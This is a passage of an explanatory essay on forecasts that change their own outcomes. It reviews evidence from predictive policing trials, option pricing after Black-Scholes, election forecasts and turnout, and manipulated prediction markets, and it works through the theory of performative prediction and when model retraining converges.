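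Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. In the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the estimated rates of drug crime were 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The urn model sent all the patrols there when it counted only discovered incidents, and about the right share after the correction. Over 300 simulated years, the allocations from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely from one run to the next. With the correction, they stayed around the right share but were still noisy.

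### Patrols that prevent the predicted crime

Patrols may also have the opposite effect. If software predicts burglaries on a street and a police car sent there in response deters the burglars, the forecast looks wrong because the police acted on it. Such a forecast is self-defeating, like the hospital's forecast of readmissions.

Mohler, Short and colleagues tested this in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013 (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its advisory board. Each day, an algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 150-metre-square boxes where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers received one set, picked at random, and didn't know there were two. The trial covered 510 days in total.

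Because the unused boxes stayed on file, the researchers could compare the algorithm's accuracy with and without patrols. In Southwest Division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map, and 3.9% on days when they had the algorithm's map. Deterrence would produce this pattern, and anyone who measured accuracy only on patrolled days would have underrated the algorithm. But the difference is between 46 crimes and 38, out of just under 1,000 in each case, and chance could easily explain it.

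The trial is better known for a 7.4% fall in crime. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by comparing each day's crime with the number of minutes officers spent in the algorithm's boxes. Each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime, or 4.3 fewer a week in each division at the average level of patrol. However, they randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, and they had less spare time on days with more crime, so the same pattern could appear even if patrols prevented no crime.

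Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem but shows little difference. In Foothill Division, for example, there were 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. Because officers patrolled on both kinds of day, the comparison tests whether the algorithm beats the analyst, not whether patrols deter crime. The trial was also too small to detect a modest advantage. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analyst did.

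Mohler and colleagues describe a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia that gives better evidence of deterrence. Researchers paired 120 high-crime locations and randomly chose one from each pair to be patrolled 16 hours a day, five days a week. The patrolled locations had 23% fewer crimes than the others. The average box in Los Angeles got about half an hour of patrol a day, so patrols there probably had a much smaller effect.

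RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) covers a 2012 trial in Louisiana. Three police districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime, and three received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime patrols. The evaluation found no statistical evidence that the predictive maps reduced crime more than the ordinary maps did.

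With only six districts, the trial could have missed a real effect. The districts with the predictive maps also used different tactics from one another, and the monthly hours they put in fell by more than 60% during the trial. In the first four months, before their effort declined, property crime in two of them fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. That drop was statistically significant, but the evaluators found it in an exploratory analysis and couldn't tell whether the tactics, the extra hours or something else had caused it. It is at most a hint of deterrence, and the trial's main result supports neither deterrence nor feedback.

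### Patrols that add to the record

Brantingham and colleagues examined arrests in the Los Angeles trial. After adjusting for the number of days, they counted 326 arrests inside the algorithm's boxes and 169 inside the analyst's. Total arrests in each division hardly changed. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.

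The algorithm seems to have mostly picked places with more crime, which would explain the doubling without feedback. Officers spent about the same amount of time in both sets of boxes, and the algorithm's boxes contained more recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9% to 8.5%, which suggests that the algorithm's boxes didn't make officers readier to arrest people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the recorded crimes may be offences that officers discovered while patrolling where the software sent them. A better test would count arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map, but the study doesn't report those arrests.

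The trial also couldn't have produced the urn model's feedback loop, because the algorithm learned from burglaries and thefts, which victims mostly report, and not from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues make this point, and warn that there may be reason for pessimism about software that uses arrests or personal information. Their result is evidence against feedback in one kind of system, and doesn't contradict the Oakland simulation, which modeled a different kind. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair to begin with either, because it compares one day's policing with another's.

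Chicago's police used personal information for the Strategic Subject List, a 2013 pilot that named 426 people at high estimated risk of gun violence. Local commanders were supposed to take preventive action. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. Lum and Isaac describe one man on the list, Robert McDaniel, who was 22 and had no violent criminal record when a commander came to his home to warn him against committing further crimes.

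Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. The two groups were equally likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but those on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. In *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), mathbabe welcomed the evaluation, having already complained that the police arrested people on their lists and then cited the arrests as proof that the lists were accurate.

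This field study fits the feedback account better than the others do. Police attention has little effect on whether a shooting victim appears in the records, but it can easily affect who becomes a suspect. If detectives looked for suspects on the list, the list would become more accurate without any change in who was shooting whom. The study wasn't randomised, though, so the people on the list may have been more likely to shoot somebody for reasons the comparison didn't account for.

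### Data that could separate the two effects

Deterrence and extra recording can cancel out in crime counts. Suppose software predicts ten crimes on a street, and police send patrols in response. The patrols prevent three burglaries but also find three drug offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded. The street still records ten crimes, so the forecast looks perfect even though it changed both which crimes happened and which were recorded.

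A force could separate the effects by randomly withholding patrols from some of the places the software picks and then comparing several measures of crime in the two groups.

| Measure of crime | If patrols only record more | If patrols only prevent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Offences that officers discover | Rise | Fall, for the same amount of searching |
| Emergency calls from the public | No change | Fall |
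| Crimes that people describe in victim surveys | No change | Fall |

If discovered offences rise while calls and survey reports fall, both effects are probably present. The force would have to compare the same type of crime across all three measures, because a fall in burglary calls isn't evidence of a change in drug possession.

Emergency calls are a plentiful and local measure of crime, but people's willingness to call depends on how much they trust the police, and patrols may change that trust. Victim surveys avoid police records, but Lum and Isaac note that national surveys don't provide reliable figures for individual neighbourhoods. Neither measure is much use for offences without a victim to report them, so the Oakland study used a health survey.

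For those offences, a force could send some patrols to places chosen at random. In the urn model, an officer who chooses districts by coin toss eventually learns their true crime rates. But most places have little crime and, as Mohler and colleagues point out, random patrols do almost nothing to reduce it. A force could limit them to a small share of its patrols and use the results to check the software. Mohler and colleagues also suggest adding patrol times and locations to the model's data. Otherwise, if patrols reduce crime on a street, the model may predict less crime there and send the patrols elsewhere.

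### Current rules and use

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. In the United States, Chicago retired its list in 2019 and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, but other uses are growing. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that uses licence plate readers to flag "suspicious" driving patterns so that officers can stop the vehicles. In September 2026 the news site Techdirt, citing a 404 Media investigation, reported that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police. If such systems are trained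 only on the stops they prompt, they will have no data on drivers who weren't stopped. In Britain, Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, but in 2025 the government announced plans for a map that would forecast crime across England and Wales by 2030.

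## Testing for feedback in markets and public forecasts

A crime forecast has no effect until an officer goes out to look for crime, but a market can react to a forecast within minutes because a price is what buyers and sellers last agreed on. If a respected analyst predicts that a share trading at 45 dollars will reach 50, people who believe the forecast have a reason to buy, and their buying pushes the price up, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

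An error on the night of the 2018 US midterm elections suggests how quickly markets can react to a forecast. At about 8:15 p.m., FiveThirtyEight's live forecast jumped to a 60% chance that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives, because its program drew biased conclusions from partial vote counts. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Because the jump was an error, a real improvement in the Republicans' chances can't explain the price moves, so the episode is more informative than most days on which a forecast and a price move together. But the vote counts were public, and some traders may have misread them on their own.

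### The Black–Scholes formula and Chicago option prices

The best-known case of a model moving prices involves options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price (the strike price) on or before a given date. In 1973, the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, and Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about the Last National Bank, published closely related work the same year.

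The formula assumes that a trader can copy an option's payoff by holding some of the shares, bought partly with borrowed money, and adjusting the holding as the share price moves. The option should therefore cost the same as the copy. This cost depends on the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility, which measures how much the share price fluctuates. Traders can look up everything except the volatility over the rest of the option's life, which they have to estimate.

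Suppose the formula gives 5 dollars for an option that is trading at 6. A trader can sell the option, build the copy for about 5 dollars and keep the difference, a form of arbitrage. If many traders do this, their selling pushes the price down towards 5. Black ran a service that gave traders the formula's prices.

When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, its prices were often far from those given by the Black-Scholes formula. Over the next few years they moved much closer, and the fit stayed good until 1987. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the fit improved because traders used the formula for arbitrage and the market changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because the formula described a pattern that was already there. For example, the formula assumes that trading costs nothing, and trading became cheaper after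 American stock exchanges gave up fixed commissions in 1975.

Cheaper trading counts as feedback only if the theory helped to bring it about, and commissions might have fallen anyway. MacKenzie and Millo make a stronger case that economics helped to create the exchange itself. Derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) had lost much of their legitimacy in the first half of the twentieth century, and economics helped to restore it.

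MacKenzie's test for this kind of influence, which Maki quotes, is whether using a model changes prices "towards greater compliance with the model". A formula that passes is a self-fulfilling forecast in the sense used here, but passing doesn't mean that any formula would have worked. According to Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, MacKenzie calls it a "crude claim" that an arbitrary formula could have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it.

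The claim is too crude because options expire, and what an option pays at expiry depends on the share price, whatever any formula predicted. Suppose a famous professor's formula had valued the same option at 10 dollars. Believers would have bought it, and the price might have reached 10 for a while. But they would have lost about 5 dollars per option on average, and anyone who knew how to copy the option for 5 would have gladly sold to them at 10. Depositors who start a bank run don't face this correction, because the run itself ruins the bank.

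### Option prices before the formula

If the formula had to be roughly right to survive, perhaps it described option prices well, and Chicago prices would have approached it even if nobody had used it. One way to check is to look at options that people traded before the formula existed.

*Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton* (Chambers and Saleuddin, 2019) compares prices from the Black-Scholes-Merton formula with those in the investment records of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who traded options on tin and copper in London between 1921 and 1931. The recorded prices differed from the formula's by 15% on average, which is similar to the error in modern markets. They also rose and fell with the volatility of the metals, as the formula requires.

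The dealers may not have needed much theory. When an option's strike price is close to the current price of the asset, its value is roughly

0.4 × asset price × yearly volatility × √(years left).

For an asset priced at 100 with 20% volatility, a three-month option is worth about 0.4 × 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4. A dealer who had learned from experience to charge twice as much for a metal that fluctuated twice as much would have come close to this formula's prices. Chambers and Saleuddin suggest something like this in a shorter article, *Did efficient options pricing lead or follow* (2019), though they call it "pure speculation". Moore and Juh similarly conclude in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes* (2006) that investors in Johannesburg between 1908 and 1922 had an intuitive grasp of what determined an option's price.

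Still, intuition left room for improvement. The Johannesburg study and two studies of American stock options in the 1870s imply errors two to three times as large as those in Keynes's trades. Chambers and Saleuddin reasonably object that the American studies relied on prices advertised to small investors, who may never have traded at them, and that Johannesburg's data came mostly from warrants, whose prices often stray from the formula even today. But their own evidence comes from prices that dealers quoted one customer for options on two metals, while Chicago traded options on stocks.

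Some economists credit the improvement in Chicago to the arrival of busy exchange trading, which makes it easier to find a buyer or seller and so to profit from a wrong price. The exchange and the formula arrived in the same year, so researchers can't separate their effects using Chicago's price history. Traders in the London metals market had no formula, but they could easily sell both the options and the underlying metal contracts short (that is, sell what they didn't own). Prices there were about as accurate as modern ones, which suggests that easy trading can account for much of the accuracy.

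The formula probably sped up the change in Chicago, but nobody has measured by how much. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, cite the case as the standard demonstration that a model "made itself true", but the price evidence can't support a claim that strong. A sharper test would take similar options on the same exchange in the same months, and compare those for which traders had bought theoretical prices with those for which they hadn't.

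### Why the fit weakened after 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) reports that the S&P 500 index fell by about 20%, while futures on it, which should have moved in step, fell by 29%. The Black-Scholes formula for pricing options assumes that prices move in small steps with constant volatility. At a volatility of 20% a year, a typical day's move is about 1.3%, so the Dow fell by some 18 times the typical move. Under the formula's assumptions, such a fall would practically never happen.

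Since then, traders have charged more for options that pay out in a crash. The change shows up in the implied volatility, which is the volatility at which the formula gives the market price. If the formula were exactly right, options on the same index with the same expiry date would all have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price. Since 1987, implied volatility has typically been higher for options with low strike prices.

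Traders kept using the formula. Chambers and Saleuddin describe how one of them, then a trader, priced an unusually large option on Canadian bonds in 1998. The trader started from the bonds' recent volatility, raised it a little because unemployment figures were due in three days and the order was so big, and put the result into the formula. Because the trader chooses the volatility, the formula can produce almost any price. Anyone testing its fit therefore has to compare options with different strike prices, or compare implied volatility with the asset's later volatility.

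The formula remained in wide use while its fit to prices got worse, which counts against the idea that use alone makes a model come true. Brisset's *On Performativity* (2017) goes further and argues that the crash proves the model was never self-fulfilling. That would follow if a self-fulfilling model had to make all its assumptions true permanently, but a model can pull prices towards its predictions for fourteen years without making crashes impossible.

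Option theory may have made the crash worse. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy based on the same idea of copying an option, which required them to sell as prices fell. When many of them sold at once, prices fell further, and the strategy required still more selling. How much this contributed to the crash is disputed. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses its title word for cases where using a model creates events that conflict with it. Portfolio insurance would be such a case if it deepened the crash, because the theory behind it assumed that investors could sell without moving the market.

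### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecast can't change the result through trading, but it may change who votes. Political scientists often describe the decision with a simple inequality, in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C.

Here P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the cost of voting. If a forecast convinces people that the result is already settled, they think P is smaller, and some who were only just willing to vote stay at home.

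The format of a forecast matters because a small lead in vote share can mean a high probability of winning. Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 people forecasts of an imaginary Senate race. Some saw one candidate's expected vote share, some saw that candidate's probability of winning, and some saw both. In this set-up, a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% expected 64.6%.

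To test whether forecasts affect voting, researchers had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Players started with 15 dollars and joined one of two teams in each of five rounds. After seeing a forecast, which the researchers had generated at random, they could pay a dollar to vote for their team. They gained two dollars if their team won and lost two if it didn't. Compared with a 50% forecast, one 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 (margin of error 3.6 to 10.2).

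The researchers detected no effect of the forecast vote share, but this doesn't rule one out. The estimated effects of one point of vote share and one point of probability were fairly similar, but the vote shares stayed within ten points of 50%, so the experiment had much less chance of detecting an effect of vote share than of probability.

In the first experiment, people who saw the 87% forecast put the candidate's chance at only 70% on average. The forecasting journalist Nate Silver correctly objected that the experiment found people underconfident. But people who saw the equivalent vote share put the chance at 60%, so the probability made the race look less close than the vote share did, and this is the relevant comparison for turnout.

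Andrew Gelman's *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) reviews the dispute, including work by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen. They agree that probabilities lead to more extreme beliefs, but across four studies with 854 people they found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Westwood's team replied that stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. In the team's own survey, 93% of people said they would vote whatever forecast they saw, which leaves little room for a difference. Gelman considers the null result too noisy to be informative, but he also doubts that such a small intervention has a large effect, and he concludes that he doesn't know.

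Evidence from real elections is mixed too. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast, so this is probably near the largest effect that information about a race can have on turnout. Trials in which people were sent postcards saying a race was close found no effect on turnout, although nobody knows how many recipients read them. To detect a one-percentage-point fall from 60% turnout, a trial would need about 38,000 people in each group, and most of them would see other forecasts anyway.

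Lower turnout doesn't change who wins if both sides lose the same share of their voters. In the game, players responded about equally whether the forecast had their team ahead or behind, which is no evidence of the bandwagon or underdog effects that Simon studied. A forecast could change the result this way only if more of one side's supporters saw it. That may have happened in 2016, when the main forecasting sites had left-leaning audiences and gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning.

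Suppose 30% of voters follow the forecasts, two thirds of these favour Clinton and the rest Donald Trump, and the forecasts lead 5% of each group to stay home. Out of every 1,000 voters, Clinton then loses ten votes and Trump five, which moves the margin by half a percentage point. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so a shift of this size would have changed the result only in Michigan. All three inputs are guesses, and doubling the share who stay home would double the shift.

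Urminsky also argues that the danger is self-limiting. In a close race the forecast is near 50% and misleads people little, and in a lopsided race even a large effect won't change the winner. This argument holds only if the forecast reflects how close the race is. In 2016 the forecasts were far from 50%, but the decisive states were very close.

The historical record won't settle the question soon. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, argues that there have been too few presidential elections to tell whether the forecasts are any good. Working out how far the forecasts changed those elections is harder still.

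### People who can bring about what they bet on

No single voter can make an election forecast come true. In some prediction markets, one person can. These markets sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. A trader who buys n contracts at price p, and can bring about the event at a cost of c, makes a profit of

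n(1 − p) − c.

In the simplest form of steering, the trader doesn't need to know anything about the world in advance. A trader can also leave the event alone and change the source that the market uses to settle the bet. Two incidents in the autumn of 2025 illustrate the difference.

On 30 October, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that users of the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket had wagered about 84,000 dollars on which words people would say during the call. Under the rules on Accrue's *What will Coinbase say during their next earnings call?*, any use of a listed word by anyone on the call counted, regardless of context, so the words counted even when recited as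 a list.

Armstrong called the stunt fun and said it "happened spontaneously" after a colleague posted a link to the market. DL News said it was unclear whether anyone at Coinbase had placed a bet, and the company said its rules forbid employees to bet on markets about it. If Armstrong's account is right, the market's existence prompted him to say the words, and nobody needed a financial motive. A price that correctly estimated what he would have said had he not seen the market would therefore have been wrong.

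Exchanges could measure this effect with a version of the withholding test. Before each call, Kalshi could draw up a list of candidate words, open markets on a random half and keep the other half private. If, over many calls, speakers used the words with open markets more often than the private ones, the markets would be causing some of the outcomes they were meant to predict.

In the other incident, Polymarket users had bet 1.3 million dollars on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, a certain intersection counted as captured if any part of it was red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Shortly before the market settled, somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance there. Polymarket paid the winners, and by the next morning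 the advance was gone from the map. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first revealed the incident.

According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, some bettors stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%. That return corresponds to a price of about 0.3 cents, which implies a roughly 0.3% chance of capture. This was a terrible forecast of the map but a good forecast of the battle, since the edit changed only the map and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town afterwards.

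Comparison with an independent record can expose such cases. Polymarket users have also questioned the institute's map of another Ukrainian city, Kupiansk, which showed Russian troops holding a railway on 29 October, just before a bet settled. Two rival maps did not show this advance. The discrepancy is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because front lines are hard to locate and careful mapmakers can disagree.

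The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank, acted faster than the authorities did. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), it called the edit unauthorised and apologised. It began marking on the map when changes were under way and when they were final. It also removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher. Nobody has publicly shown that the researcher placed a bet. The institute objected to betting sites using its maps at all.

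Responsible Statecraft reported at the time that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees prediction markets in the United States, didn't address insider trading in them. It quoted a commentator who considered the legal consequences "virtually non-existent". American commodities law as written is stricter than that, because it already bans manipulating the contracts it covers, but a ban deters few people if they don't expect anyone to enforce it.

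### When influence is large

The size of the audience and its trust in the forecaster determine how many people act on a forecast. How far their trades move the price depends on how thin the market is. If 10,000 people read a forecast and 2% trust it enough to stake 50 dollars each, they stake 10,000 dollars in total. That moves the price by five points in a market where 2,000 dollars moves it by one point, but by only a hundredth of a point in a market where a one-point move takes a million dollars.

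Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a more general measure called performative power, which is how much a firm could change people's behaviour on average by changing its predictions. A firm has little performative power if people can easily compare its forecasts with others, and much more if they have to rely on the firm, as lenders often do with credit ratings. Estimating performative power requires some of the same experiments as before, because how strongly people respond to a firm can't be inferred from its size.

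A thin market is easy to move, but it offers manipulators little to win because there are few people to bet against. The Coinbase market was too small to justify much effort, but reading out five words took almost none. The risk of manipulation therefore depends mostly on how few people control the outcome and how easily they can change it. An auditor should check this for the settlement source as well as the event. At 0.3 cents each, a thousand dollars' worth of Myrnohrad contracts would have paid about 331,000 dollars, if anyone had been willing to sell that many. Changing the event would have required capturing the intersection, but one person with permission to edit a map could change the source.

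## Retraining until the model fits the data it causes

When a model's forecasts stop matching the results, most organisations refit it to newer data. Suppose the lender whose borrowers default with probability 0.08 + 0.5 × s starts by announcing a score of 8%. It sees 12% default, so it refits the model to 12% and sees 14%, then 15%, and so on towards 16%, where the score matches the result. Only the score has changed during this process, though the lender's analysts might blame a changing market.

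In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process settles down. Their framework is more general than a response function because the model can give different people different forecasts, and people can react by changing their features (the facts the model uses, such as how many credit lines they have) as well as their outcomes.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a single case z, its performative risk is

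PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

This is hard to minimise directly, because changing θ changes the data as well as the fit, and nobody can observe D(θ) without deploying θ. Retraining avoids the difficulty by treating the latest data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call the procedure repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ).

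A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe checking for stability by collecting data while the model is in use and testing whether the model that fits those data best beats the current one. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. The lender's 16% passes this check even though it doubles the default rate.

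### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is how much the feature matters by itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. After somebody deploys θ, the model that best fits the new tosses has parameter μ + εθ. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and the first model has θ = 0, so it forecasts 50% for every toss.

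| Round | θ in use | Forecast when X = +1 | Heads when X = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |

Each round of retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance to θ = 0.25, which is μ/(1 − ε). At that point the model forecasts 75% when X = +1 and 25% when X = −1, and both forecasts come true. Without the model's influence, the figures would have been 70% and 30%. (A model with θ = 1/3 has a lower performative risk, although its forecasts are wrong.)

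Retraining can also settle when forecasts are self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an app that predicts journey times. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 10, and each minute the forecast rises above 30 deters enough drivers to save half a minute. If the app forecasts 40 minutes on rainy days, the trip takes 35. If it then forecasts 35, more people drive and the trip takes 37.5. A forecast of 37.5 leads to a trip of 36.25, and the forecasts continue to alternate above and below 36 minutes 40 seconds, by less each time, until they settle there.

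### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if people don't react too strongly and the loss has a suitable shape.

Sensitivity measures how much the data changes in response to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most ε × d. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of sand, this would be the average distance the grains travel under the most efficient plan for turning one pile into the other.

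The loss has to be γ-strongly convex, meaning that as θ changes, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. There is then a single best fit, and the loss rises as θ moves away from it. The loss also has to be β-smooth, so that moving a data point by a distance d changes the slope of the loss by at most β × d.

By the theorem, if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance. The proof compares the results of retraining from two different models.

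1. Start with two models, A and B, a distance d apart. Deploy each of them, and the resulting sets of data differ by at most εd.
2. Refit each model to its own data. B's refit lies at the bottom of the loss curve for B's data, where the slope is zero.
3. At that same point, work out the slope of the loss on A's data instead. The data differ by at most εd, so the slope is at most βεd.
4. Because of strong convexity, the slope at any point is at least γ times the distance to the bottom of the curve. B's refit is therefore at most βεd/γ away from the bottom of A's curve, which is A's refit.

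So one round of retraining multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged. Retraining finds this stable model even if nobody knows the distribution map, whereas Simon's argument with the pencil gave no way to find a fixed point.

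A model that settles may still have a very large influence on the outcome it predicts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider an estimate θ of an average that is itself 10 + εθ. With their loss, γ and β both equal 1, so the theorem applies whenever ε is below 1, and retraining settles at 10/(1 − ε). If ε = 0.2, the estimate settles at 12.5, and one round of retraining from 10 brings it within 1 of that value. If ε = 0.9, the estimate settles at 100, ten times what the average would have been without the model's influence, and takes 43 rounds to get within 1 of it. If ε = 1.1, the estimates run 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and keep growing.

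### How retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which retraining never settles. It could describe an app that announces the probability θ of a traffic jam on a certain road. If θ is below 1/2, everybody takes the road and it jams; otherwise everybody avoids it. After a jam, the forecast that best fits the data is 1. When the app announces 1, the road stays clear and the best fit becomes 0. When it announces 0, the road jams and the cycle repeats. No single forecast is stable, and the theorem doesn't apply because a tiny change in θ across 1/2 changes every outcome.

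Even a weak influence can cause a cycle like this if the loss has no curvature. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ for some small positive ε. Deploying θ = 1 makes y positive, so the loss is then lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the loss is lowest at θ = 1 again. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point, however small ε is.

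Adding a penalty of γθ²/2 to the loss can fix this. Each refit then changes θ to −(ε/γ)θ, so θ shrinks towards zero as long as γ is larger than ε. Many practitioners already add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. The penalty also gives them some control over whether retraining settles, since they can choose γ but not how people react. But a heavy penalty can make the model fit the data badly.

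The theorem's condition is sufficient for retraining to converge, but retraining sometimes converges without it. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail when any part of the condition is missing.

### A simulation of borrowers who game the score

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender to see how retraining behaves with a more realistic model. They used records of 18,357 people from a credit-scoring dataset on Kaggle, a data science competition website. About 45% of these people had defaulted. The lender predicts default from ten features using logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

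The simulated borrowers can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. They want a low predicted risk, but changing a feature has a cost that rises with the square of the change. The best compromise is to change the feature from x to

x − εθ,

where θ is the weight the model gives that feature. If the model counts open credit lines against people, they close some. A larger ε means that changes are cheaper, so borrowers make bigger ones.

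The model settled after a few rounds of retraining when ε was small, but never settled when ε was large. In a smaller version with two features, a large ε made the model swing back and forth. At ε = 80, Perdomo and colleagues also tracked the loss and accuracy in each round, before and after the borrowers reacted.

Only one of the values of ε tested, 0.01, was low enough for the theorem to apply. The features are in units of standard deviations, so at ε = 0.01 a borrower facing a weight of 0.5 changes the feature by only 0.005 standard deviations. In this setting, the theorem therefore covers only borrowers who barely react. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the same simulator with ε = 100, about 10,000 times the limit, and still found a stable model by retraining until it stopped changing.

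A real lender doesn't know ε, but it could check whether successive models are getting closer together. In the coin example, retraining changes θ by 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008, so each change is a fifth of the one before. If the changes stay the same size or grow, the lender has a reason to stop automatic retraining, although a recession could produce the same pattern.

The simulation isn't evidence about how real borrowers behave, because Perdomo and colleagues made up the response rule and nobody in the dataset had reacted to the model. They also kept each person's outcome fixed, so a borrower who closes a credit line looks safer but is as likely to default as before. The simulation therefore leaves out the loop in which the score affects the interest rate and the interest rate affects default, the subject of Karlan and Zinman's experiment. The rule also makes the lender's task easier,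 because it shifts every borrower by the same amount and leaves good and bad risks as far apart as they were.

Later research hasn't filled this gap. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that followed each one. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and possibly unethical if some of the models were bad. It would also cover only the models the researchers tried. Most experiments in the field instead add an invented response to an existing dataset, as the credit simulation does.

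### How often to release a new model

Repeated risk minimisation requires the lender to see the full distribution of borrowers after each deployment, but real results arrive one loan at a time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two ways to learn from them. With greedy deployment, the lender adjusts the model slightly after each result and uses the new version at once. With lazy deployment, the lender still adjusts the model after each result but releases a new version only after a batch of results, and the batches grow over time. Both methods approach the stable model if ε < γ/β.

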